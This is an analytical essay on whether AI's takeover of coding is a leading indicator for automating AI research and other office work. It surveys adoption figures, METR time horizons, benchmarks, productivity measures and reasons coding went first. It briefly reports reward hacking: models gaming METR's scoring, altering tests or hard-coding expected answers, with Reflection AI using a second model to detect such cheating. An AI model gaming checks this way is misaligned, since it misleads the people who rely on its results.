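# Is software engineering a leading indicator for the automation of AI research and other work?

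## What is software engineering supposed to predict?

AI changed programming before it changed most other work, and it did so first inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Executives at OpenAI and Google gave figures of about 80% and 75% that spring (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

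Other organizations can buy the same models but use agents much less than OpenAI does. Codex is OpenAI's agent, which can run commands and edit files as well as answer questions. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost every active OpenAI worker used Codex each week. Among people at other organizations who used ChatGPT or Codex, 17.3% had used Codex in the previous four weeks. The share was under 1% among people with personal accounts.

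Many people treat the change in coding as a leading indicator of something larger, meaning, in economists' terms, a measure that changes before another one does, regularly enough that people can forecast the second change from the first. They often disagree, without noticing, about what the second change is.

### Coding, software engineering and automation

Coding is writing, changing and debugging code. Software engineering also includes deciding what to build, testing it, delivering it and maintaining it. An AI system can therefore do nearly all of the coding while people still do much of the software engineering. This is roughly the case at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code and engineers direct it and review its work.

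Automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do, and it can be partial. Assistance leaves the task with the person, as when a chatbot suggests a formula and an accountant decides whether to use it. Products don't divide neatly between the two, because people sometimes only converse with Codex and sometimes delegate work to ChatGPT. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex exchanges and 21.9% of ChatGPT exchanges used at least one external tool.

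Writers on AI research and development (AI R&D, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable) define automation differently. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) use the term when AI carries out parts of that work, and they stress that the degree can vary from a program that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, uses a wider definition in *When AI Builds AI* that includes any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. Under that definition, a tool that finishes an engineer's half-typed line counts if it saves time. Two people can therefore agree that AI is automating AI research but expect quite different things to happen next.

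### Three claims that people run together

One claim, that automated coding predicts automated AI research, is an inference from a part to the whole. Chan and colleagues divide AI R&D into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. Code matters in all four, but writing it is mostly part of designing experiments. People in the field have long tended to treat the part as the whole. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, researchers described six areas of their work, including creating hypotheses and studying other people's results. When asked what AI would automate, every participant concentrated on software engineering tasks.

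A different claim is that AI's skill at coding tasks, such as fixing bugs, predicts its skill at other computer work, such as drafting contracts. The best-known version is *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), a February 2026 essay by Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. The essay compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had grasped what the coronavirus was about to do. Many readers encountered the warning in the form used in the headline of Padmanabhan (2026), *If your job happens on a screen, AI is coming*.

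The remaining claim is about organizations more than models. It holds that heavy use of AI in frontier companies (those that train the most capable models) foretells heavy use across the economy. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a report on its business customers, calls the company's research on its own staff "a leading indicator" of what the shift to agents can look like inside an "AI-native organization". The phrase is careful, since most organizations are not AI-native. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, acknowledge that the company is an unusually favorable place for agents. Its workers know the models well, face no limits on how much they use them, and often work on tasks close to the systems under development. Johnston and colleagues still think OpenAI shows what use may look like later, "when adoption frictions are minimal". The dispute is about that condition. OpenAI's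 current use is a fair guide to other companies' near future if the frictions are habits that will fade in a couple of years, but it may be a poor one if they come from regulation, confidential data or work that nobody has written down.

A milder version uses what happens to software engineers at some companies to predict what will happen to software engineers at others. *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* (Stinebrickner-Kauffman) drew on interviews with more than 25 engineers, managers and other technology workers in 2025, and assumed that patterns in technology companies could foreshadow changes for engineering teams in other industries. This prediction needs much less evidence than a forecast about medical or legal work.

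Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. AI companies could automate most of their research while the average insurer still uses a chatbot only to edit letters. Models could become as good at tax law as at Python, but tax offices could take a decade to let them work on returns. Coding agents could spread to every company that employs a programmer while a few hundred people still choose which AI experiments to run. Each claim also needs different evidence. A forecast about AI research depends on what researchers do all day and which tasks limit the pace of the rest. A forecast about other computer work depends on how well models perform outside code, and a forecast about adoption depends on how firms buy AI tools, permit their use and reorganize work around them.

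### What makes a leading indicator good

Building permits are a familiar example of a leading indicator. In most of the United States, a builder needs a local permit before starting a house, so permits rise before construction does, and forecasters watch the monthly count for that reason.

Permits predict house building well for four reasons. The permit comes before the house, because the law generally requires it. The lag is fairly stable, since builders usually start a single-family house within a month or two of getting the permit and take most of a year to finish it. Permits and houses also share causes, such as cheap mortgages and confident buyers. Finally, permits give few false alarms. Some lapse, particularly when credit is hard to get, but most lead to houses. Share prices give more false alarms, because they often fall before a recession but also fall at many other times.

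Coding easily passes the test of order, since AI took over coding before legal work or most of AI research. But this is weak evidence that coding is a leading indicator, because some kind of work will always be automated first, and it need not predict what happens to the rest.

The lag between automated coding and automated research is much harder to estimate. Forecasters can measure how long houses take to follow permits because they have decades of monthly figures on both, through booms and slumps. Automated coding is a single episode that isn't over, so nobody can compute the usual delay from past cases. Estimates have to come from trends in test scores, from earlier technologies, or from a model of how research works.

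False alarms are also hard to count, because a forecast can only fail if it has a date. No amount of waiting would refute "Other office jobs will follow," and without a date it gives a pension fund or a university very little to plan with. "Other office jobs will follow within three years" is far more useful because it can turn out to be wrong.

We have no measured lag between the automation of coding and the later change it is supposed to predict, and no record of correct and incorrect predictions, so the case for the indicator depends mostly on whether there is a good reason for the two to move together. If there is, a single episode can still be informative.

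### Common cause and direct cause

Coding might lead other work because progress in both depends on models becoming more able in general. On this account, the improvement shows first in code because conditions there are favorable. OpenAI points out that codebases give agents clear context and that tests make their output easier to verify. Gains in coding would then be a sign of gains to come elsewhere, but not their cause. If a company trained its models hard on code and nothing else, their coding scores would rise, but the rise would be almost no evidence that the models had improved at work on contracts or medical notes.

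Alternatively, progress in coding might help cause the later change. Better coding agents let AI researchers build and run more experiments, which lead to models that are better at other work too, including law and medicine. OpenAI says software moved first partly because progress in coding helps accelerate AI R&D.

These accounts lead to different forecasts from the same facts. Suppose an AI company spends a year improving its models at code and neglects everything else. If only the common cause operates, the jump in coding does not signal that other occupations are about to be automated. If the direct cause is strong, improvements elsewhere should still follow once faster research has produced a new model.

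The accounts also differ about the lag. Under a common cause, the delay depends mainly on how much harder the next kind of work is for models. Under a direct cause, the delay could shrink because each improved model speeds up work on the next. Past delays would then overestimate future ones, making coding least reliable for predicting timing where timing matters most. But slow steps would counteract this speedup. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, states that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became a new bottleneck once Claude was producing far more of it.

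Both causes may well operate together, but neither explains much about adoption. For example, a model still needs permission to read an insurer's files, whatever made it better.

### Capability, use and effect

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up measurements of capability, use and effect. Capability is what a model can do in tests. Use is how much people rely on it in their work. Effect is what results from that use, such as more software, faster research, cheaper legal advice, or a change in the number of jobs.

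Years can pass between a model being able to do a job, an organization using it, and customers benefiting. Suppose that in 2026 a model can settle insurance claims as accurately as an experienced claims handler. The insurer's lawyers, regulator and IT department don't let it into the claims system until 2029. Handlers then check every decision, and disputed claims still wait for an inspector to visit the house, so customers aren't paid any faster until the insurer reorganizes its inspections in 2032. Someone relying only on test scores would have dated the automation of claims handling to 2026, six years before customers saw a difference.

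Gaps between test results and automation have already appeared, though so far only over months. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on realistic tasks from a wide range of American occupations and compares their work with that of industry experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon after the test came out. Yet according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), AI's economic impact was still muted in February 2026, so the test was falling short as a leading indicator of automation. Epoch AI attributes this to tests needing clean, self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, which are rare in ordinary work.

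The gap between capability and use is clearest in the Codex figures. Johnston and colleagues reason that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. Use varies enormously, so they conclude that adoption also depends on access to files, managers' expectations, staff skills and arrangements for checking the output.

AI use can also outpace its effect on productivity, even at a frontier company. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

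Chan and colleagues make this distinction in their proposals for tracking AI R&D. They treat capability tests as leading indicators of whether AI *could* automate the work. To find out whether it *has*, they would survey staff and look at how researchers spend their time and how much companies involve AI in high-stakes decisions. They propose separate measures for the consequences for AI progress and human oversight.

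The 80% figure at Anthropic measures AI use for one kind of task at one company. A forecast about lawyers based on it would need separate evidence that the figure carries over to another kind of work and to another kind of employer. If the forecast is about jobs, it would also need evidence of how use affects employment.

### The main positions

CSET describes two camps. Some observers see the growing role of AI inside leading companies as evidence that fully automated AI R&D is on the way, while others see little more than an extension of the software tools researchers already had. Anthropic thinks the most likely outcome is that AI development becomes substantially automated while people still set its direction and judge the results. It considers an AI system that designs its own successor possible but not inevitable. Forethought argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence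 Explosion?* that full automation of AI R&D would make progress much faster, and that whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on whether the feedback from AI improving AI outweighed diminishing returns.

Shumer expects what happened to programmers to happen to most people who work at a screen. OpenAI presents its heaviest business users as leading a shift that is already spreading from engineering to legal, sales and recruiting departments. Epoch AI expects a job to be automated later than its listed tasks, because people move to whatever the machine still cannot do.

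In 2025, Stinebrickner-Kauffman heard three competing predictions about software engineers: cheaper software would increase demand for them, AI would be another layer of tools like earlier programming languages, and their jobs would be among the first to go. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) also use software as the test case, but they conclude that most other professions are probably "even more cushioned" against mass layoffs.

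## How much of software engineering has been automated?

How much of software engineering AI has automated depends on the measure. In tests, the best public models succeed about half the time on self-contained programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days. They do less well when their work has to meet the standards of a codebase's maintainers. Engineers at Anthropic merge many times more code than they did in 2024, but evidence from public projects suggests that the amount of finished software grows much more slowly than the amount of code. In the best-known controlled trial of whether AI speeds programmers up, from early 2025, AI slowed them down.

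### Time horizons

The most widely quoted measure of coding capability is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times people on tasks before testing AI models on them. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. METR then runs the model six times on each task and checks for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead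 of doing the work.

That gives each task a success rate and a human time, and METR fits a logistic curve through the points. The curve is S-shaped, falling from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where k sets how steeply success falls and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. If k were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would reach 80% only on tasks of an hour or less.

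The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often misread it as how long the model can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer therefore learns fairly little from the horizon about whether a model can do a particular task.

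*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025 and estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later version of the paper, retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. By January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

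By then METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, a few successes can change the estimate a lot, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks were more often guesses than measurements. In May METR added a warning to its chart that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

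New, harder tasks followed in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about thirtyfold, or five doublings. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the ratio is rough, but the change of tasks is unlikely to account for much of the increase.

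### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR rejects the claim that its chart shows AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes many people sharing it as evidence of this. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people it times are new to the code, like a freelancer on the first day, and an engineer who has spent years on the project might finish a "27-hour" task in much less time. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

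Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR-style time horizons from models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks. Naam then compared them with horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google, using what the companies have published about their internal agents. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

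I wouldn't put much weight on those exact multiples, since they start from an extrapolation and not from METR's own measurements.

The direct figures support the same conclusion, however. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. The success rate is therefore close to 50% on tasks far shorter than 27 hours.

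Part of the gap exists because METR designs its tasks to be possible and well specified, while a researcher in a hurry may ask for something vague or impossible, which counts against the agent. But researchers also help their agents, which nobody does in METR's tests. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The time horizon therefore looks like a good measure of how quickly models are improving at well-specified programming, but a poor guide to how long an engineer can leave an agent alone.

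METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. The staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code can pass its tests and still be rejected. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to add, and they turn down working code if it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or comes with tests that wouldn't catch a bug.

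Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around that decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*) recruited more than 20 maintainers to write tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also specified which faults would make them reject a change outright. A solution with any of those faults scores zero, and the others earn a weighted score for qualities such as correctness, good tests, sensible scope and style.

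Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the second version, appeared in October with larger tasks and stricter grading. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Cognition contrasts its approach with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. That task asks for a faster replacement for part of a network analysis library and specifies what to cover, what to leave out, and a minimum speedup of 5,000 times. A FrontierCode prompt might mention a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and the agent has to realize that the maintainer would want both fixed.

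Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in October, 45.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3%, down from 47.5% on the easier version 1.1, so the harder test separated models that had looked similar. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The percentage of changes that a maintainer would merge should be at least as high as these scores, because an acceptable solution can still lose points for lesser faults. A solution may be useful even if it scores zero, because an engineer reading it might need only a few minutes to correct the fault. FrontierCode measures how well a model would do as an independent contributor, which is a harder job than helping an engineer who reviews everything. Its tasks come from well-run public projects, but most companies' private code is probably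 messier and less well documented.

### AI's share of code at frontier companies

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged before it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, the share was above 80%. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-generated brief on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that it passed 90% in September, citing Anthropic's amended stock-market filing.

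Google's 75% from the spring may not be exactly comparable to Anthropic's figure, which counts merged code. Google's figure is for "new code", which could include unmerged code.

At OpenAI's 2025 developer conference, chief executive Sam Altman said that Codex users wrote almost all of the company's new code, as quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman*. His statement doesn't establish what share of that code AI wrote, because a programmer who asked Codex for one test and typed everything else by hand would be a Codex user.

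Anthropic also tracks how many lines of code its engineers merge per day, a figure that was flat from 2021 through 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, according to Kwa (2026), an analysis by a METR researcher. For the third quarter, 金融界 reports more than 45 times the 2024 average, a strange jump after a rise of about 40% the quarter before. Stronger models may explain some of it. Anthropic may also have switched from measuring the typical engineer, as the eightfold figure did, to taking an average, which can rise sharply when a few people run large numbers of agents.

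The shares are also hard to reconcile with the output figures. If engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything they merged in 2024. It seems unlikely that people who spend their days directing agents also write 60% more code themselves. For the amount of human-written code to have stayed level, Claude's share would have to be 87.5%, or about 98% with output at 45 times the 2024 level. The reported shares of "more than 80%" and "more than 90%" could be that high. If they aren't, Anthropic's count probably credits people with some code that Claude wrote.

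Recording who wrote the code during the work would settle such questions. *SWE-chat* (2026) does this for open-source developers who install a program that logs their sessions with coding agents and marks each line as human or AI. By September 2026 the dataset covered more than 700 public codebases, with over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls (agent actions such as running a command or editing a file), or roughly nine tool calls per prompt. The developers all volunteered and work in public, so the dataset can't show what share of code AI writes across the whole industry.

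OpenAI has measured how much its researchers use agents, rather than how much of the code agents write. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. Ranked by agent use, the median researcher consumed more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. Running time includes failed attempts, so these figures measure how heavily researchers rely on agents, not how much the agents accomplish.

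### From more code to more software

METR (2026) shares Anthropic's doubt that lines of code track productivity, and Kwa sets out several ways in which the eightfold figure could mislead.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Kwa takes roughly 1.83 as a central estimate, which would reduce an eightfold increase to about 4.4. That estimate comes from only ten people using older models. Kwa also doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because output more than tripled after AI was already writing the majority of Anthropic's code.

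People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistical methods for one sanity check. Such code is worth much less per line than the code people used to write by hand. The average also depends on who is counted. Anthropic divides by everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so salespeople who start coding would probably pull the average down. Kwa still expects a real gain in researchers' output, but one well short of eightfold.

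Epoch AI measured effort instead of length. Three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each of 7,524 changes merged into the public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. Epoch AI then added up the hours per day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8.2% of their working days.

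The share was 2.0% a year earlier, though that figure came from only 101 working days, and about 1% in the second half of 2025. It rose clearly in 2026. Even in 2026, three-quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours' worth of work, although contributors may also have been working on private code on those days. The three models' estimates mostly ranked the changes in the same order of size but differed on how long they would take. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

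The gap between code and software is clearest on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. A release is a version that developers have packaged for other people to use. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses a study in which AI use raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on releases. Some of the extra code probably went into unfinished work or was waiting for people to review it. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure. Each release could contain more improvements than before, so counting them could understate the gain, and some releases may never find any users.

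The number of new packages, which are reusable pieces of software that other programmers can install, has grown faster since coding agents arrived, which *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) dates to February 2025. Growth in new packages rose to 23% on PyPI, the main public collection for the Python language, and to 123% on crates.io, its counterpart for Rust. The paper does not conclude that agents caused the increase or that it amounts to more usable software. It also tracks agents by the labels that some of them attach to their work, and Claude Code accounts for 87% of the changes labeled in this way. That share probably depends as much on which tools label their work as on which ones programmers use, because code pasted in from a chatbot carries no label.

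### Do programmers work faster?

A randomized trial can show how long the same work would have taken without AI, which counting code can't. METR ran one with open-source developers in early 2025, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI so that easy tasks wouldn't collect on one side of the comparison. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20% on average.

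Kwa attributes part of this to inexperience with AI tools, which is no longer a problem for Anthropic's engineers. The models were also far weaker then, with a best time horizon of about an hour, so the trial is poor evidence about what AI does for programmers today. It still shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool is helping them.

METR could not repeat the trial with newer models. According to Kwa, AI was helping so much by 2026 that developers' preference for using it ruled out a randomized experiment. Participants would have to do some of their work without AI, and the developers who benefit most from it have the strongest reason to refuse. Others might take part but leave out the tasks where they most want AI's help. The trial would then mostly measure the people and tasks that benefit least. METR (2026) has been exploring other approaches, including automated analysis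 of coding agents' session records.

Recent estimates of uplift (how many times faster people work with AI than without it) come mostly from surveys. Participants in a METR survey estimated theirs at about 2 times on average. At Anthropic, the median answer in March 2026 was 4 times as much output. The developers in the 2025 trial believed they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed when the true figure was about 0.8, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If people still overestimate by that much, the survey answers would shrink to about 1.3 and 2.7. The error may have changed since then, but it would have to be much larger than it was in 2025 to eliminate the gain.

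### The measures compared

| Measure | Latest value | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of public models on checkable, mostly software tasks, from Kinniment and colleagues | Up to 27 hours at 50% success (November 2026) | Success on vague requests or on work that requires knowing the project |
| Score on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | How useful the code is to an engineer who can correct it |
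| Share of code that AI writes | Anthropic: over 90% (September 2026). OpenAI: about 80%, and Google: 75% (spring 2026) | Who decided what to build, and how much checking the code needed |
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic, from 金融界 | Over 45 times the 2024 average (third quarter of 2026) | Whether the extra code is useful |
| Working days with over 24 hours' worth of unaided work, from Epoch AI | 8.2% of core Codex contributors' days (second quarter of 2026) | Time actually saved |
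| GitHub lines and releases, from *Where is the acceleration of science?* | Lines up more than tenfold, releases far less (2026) | Whether each release contains more, or has any users |
| Measured speed in METR's randomized trial, from Kwa | About 20% slower with AI (early 2025) | The effect of current models |
| Self-reported uplift, from Kwa | About 2 times in METR's survey, 4 times at Anthropic (2026) | Real speed, which people have misjudged before |

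## Why was coding automated first?

People who write about AI give seven main explanations. Computers can check code by running it. The internet holds a vast amount of code. The people who build AI are programmers, and their employers want faster AI research. Programmers are numerous and well paid, few laws restrict who may write software, and the work happens in text on a computer.

All seven explanations may be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts. Accounting, for example, should follow coding if it shares the advantage that let coding go first, but if that advantage is peculiar to coding, then coding's automation is a poor guide to accounting.

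### A reward for every attempt

AI companies first train a language model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring actions become more likely. According to SemiAnalysis, this has worked best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI, which releases models for anyone to download, makes coding tasks from real changes to software projects. The company restores the code to its state before the change. It keeps tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new, plus tests that should pass on both, to check that a solution doesn't break anything else. The model gets a description of the problem and a copy of the old code, and it earns credit only if its solution passes the tests.

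Training then compares attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries a task eight times and two attempts pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training makes the choices in the two successes more likely and those in the six failures less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so Reflection AI discarded tasks that were too easy or too hard.

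Reflection AI generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks. A person grading one attempt per minute would need more than 800 years of full-time work to grade them all. The share of programming-contest problems the model reliably solved rose from roughly 10% to roughly 70% during training.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *Verifiability* that a model can practice a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each. Wei goes further in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposing that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked. Nobody has measured the proportionality, so the "law"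 is best read as a rule of thumb.

Code with good tests has most of these properties, though models sometimes cheat by altering the tests or writing the expected answers into the program. Reflection AI therefore uses another model to inspect solutions that pass the tests, and cancels the credit for any that cheated.

AI lags at production engineering, the job of keeping live software systems running, even though the work is close to coding. Beckett (2026) thinks the lack of a feedback loop like coding's matters more than the lack of training data, which is the usual explanation. When coding, an engineer can compile and test a program in seconds, over and over, with no person needed to interpret the result. AI companies also employ production engineers and pay them well, so familiarity with the work and high wages can't easily explain the difference.

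If coding was automated first mainly because it is easy to check, other work should be automated in order of how easily a computer can check it. That order may have little to do with how hard people find the work.

### Public code

Programmers publish their work, often with comments explaining their decisions. Stinebrickner-Kauffman points out that no comparable public collection exists for event planners or virtual assistants.

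Public code also supplies exercises for reinforcement learning. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes turning public code changes into more than 100,000 working test environments in 12 programming languages. The original change shows that a solution exists, and the tests that came with it are used to grade new attempts. But the KwaiKAT team's automated system could rebuild only 57.2% of the projects it tried, up from 16.5% before improvements.

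In 2025, Stinebrickner-Kauffman interviewed a startup founder who was building apps for a niche platform with little public code. AI tools were not very good at writing code for it, although programmers could presumably run and test their code as on any other platform. This suggests that the amount of training data mattered separately from how easily code could be checked, at least for the models of that time.

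Having data already available may matter less as companies learn to buy or generate it. Reflection AI gathered several million tasks from public collections, outside vendors and its own generators, then kept nearly one million. Training models in a field without a public archive was once close to impossible, but might now be possible at a high cost.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task produces data that helps automate that task, and some of the data also helps automate others. When chains of useful data connect all tasks, automation eventually reaches all of them. This can take a long time, because a core of data-rich tasks may keep improving while producing little data that helps automate the rest. On this account, the automation of coding is a much better guide to whether other work will be automated than to when.

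### Familiarity, money and rules

Engineers at AI companies can quickly judge a coding tool by using it themselves, but they need outside experts to judge a tool for doctors or lawyers. The companies also want better coding tools for their own research. Both causes make AI research more likely to be automated next, but neither gives a particular reason to expect progress in accounting.

High wages and a large market would favor automating law, finance and medicine first, since an hour saved there is worth a lot. The market for coding tools did grow fast. Stinebrickner-Kauffman notes that Cursor, an AI coding product, had passed $200 million in annual revenue by spring 2025.

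Regulation affects how AI is used more than what it can do. A company can put AI-written code into an ordinary app without asking a licensing board, but a hospital cannot let a model replace a licensed nurse. Licensed work will therefore probably be automated later than coding.

Coding was easier to automate partly because programmers work in text on a computer. Their tools accept typed commands, so a model that produces only text can edit files, run programs and read the results. Much office software is operated by clicking through menus, which is an obstacle but not a permanent one. Nursing has a much larger obstacle because it requires physical work with patients.

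### Which jobs resemble coding?

Four kinds of work share these advantages to very different degrees:

| Work | Automatic checking | Public examples | AI companies' own interest | Market | License | Text on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Yes, if written in a formal language | Many papers, fewer formal proofs | High | Small | No | Yes |
| Accounting | Partly: totals must match, but some entries need judgment | Few, since most ledgers are private | Low | Large | For some work, such as audits | Mostly |
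| Legal drafting | Little: a dispute may test a clause years later | Many laws and rulings, fewer private contracts | Low | Large | Often | Yes |
| Nursing | Little | Few, since records are confidential | Low | Large | Yes | Mostly not |

Mathematics resembles coding in almost every way except the size of its market. Whether accounting or law is likely to be automated first depends on which cause matters more. Automatic checking would favor accounting, while public text would favor law.

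Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to rank every American occupation by how feasible it would be to train AI to do it with reinforcement learning. They had an AI model rate 17,951 work tasks from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easily a computer could verify the result and simulate the setting. They converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 100 and gave zero to tasks that need a body, about 41% of the total.

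Data entry keyers have the highest feasibility score of any occupation, 71, and bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks score 62. Computer and mathematical occupations average 47, and business and financial ones 42. If feasibility alone set the order, AI would have taken over data entry and payroll before programming. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that low pay weakens the business case for automating some high-scoring jobs. The scores are also averages over whole occupations, and programmers do much besides writing code.

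Across all tasks, scores for how well AI can learn a task by practice have a correlation of 0.88 with a well-known index of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. This is mostly because physical work scores low on both. Among tasks that people can do on a computer, the correlation falls to 0.15. A forecaster who asks what AI can already help with would therefore list very different office jobs from one who asks what AI can learn by practice.

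### Mathematics and cryptography came next

The checkability explanation led to a testable forecast. Wei predicted in 2025 that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem with the five properties. Karpathy's essay, which Willison (2025) quoted that November, named mathematics alongside code as an area of rapid progress. AI models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, so this was not a blind prediction. But contest problems are very different from open research questions, which AI began to answer in significant numbers in 2026.

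In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus then settled nine more Erdős problems and wrote its proofs in Lean, according to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. In August, an internal OpenAI model solved ten open problems across mathematics and theoretical computer science. Finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the company's public prices, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

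Lean is a programming language for proofs. A mathematician or a model writes the claim and every step of the argument as code, and a small program checks that each step follows. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps in an argument with plausible-sounding text, which Lean rejects.

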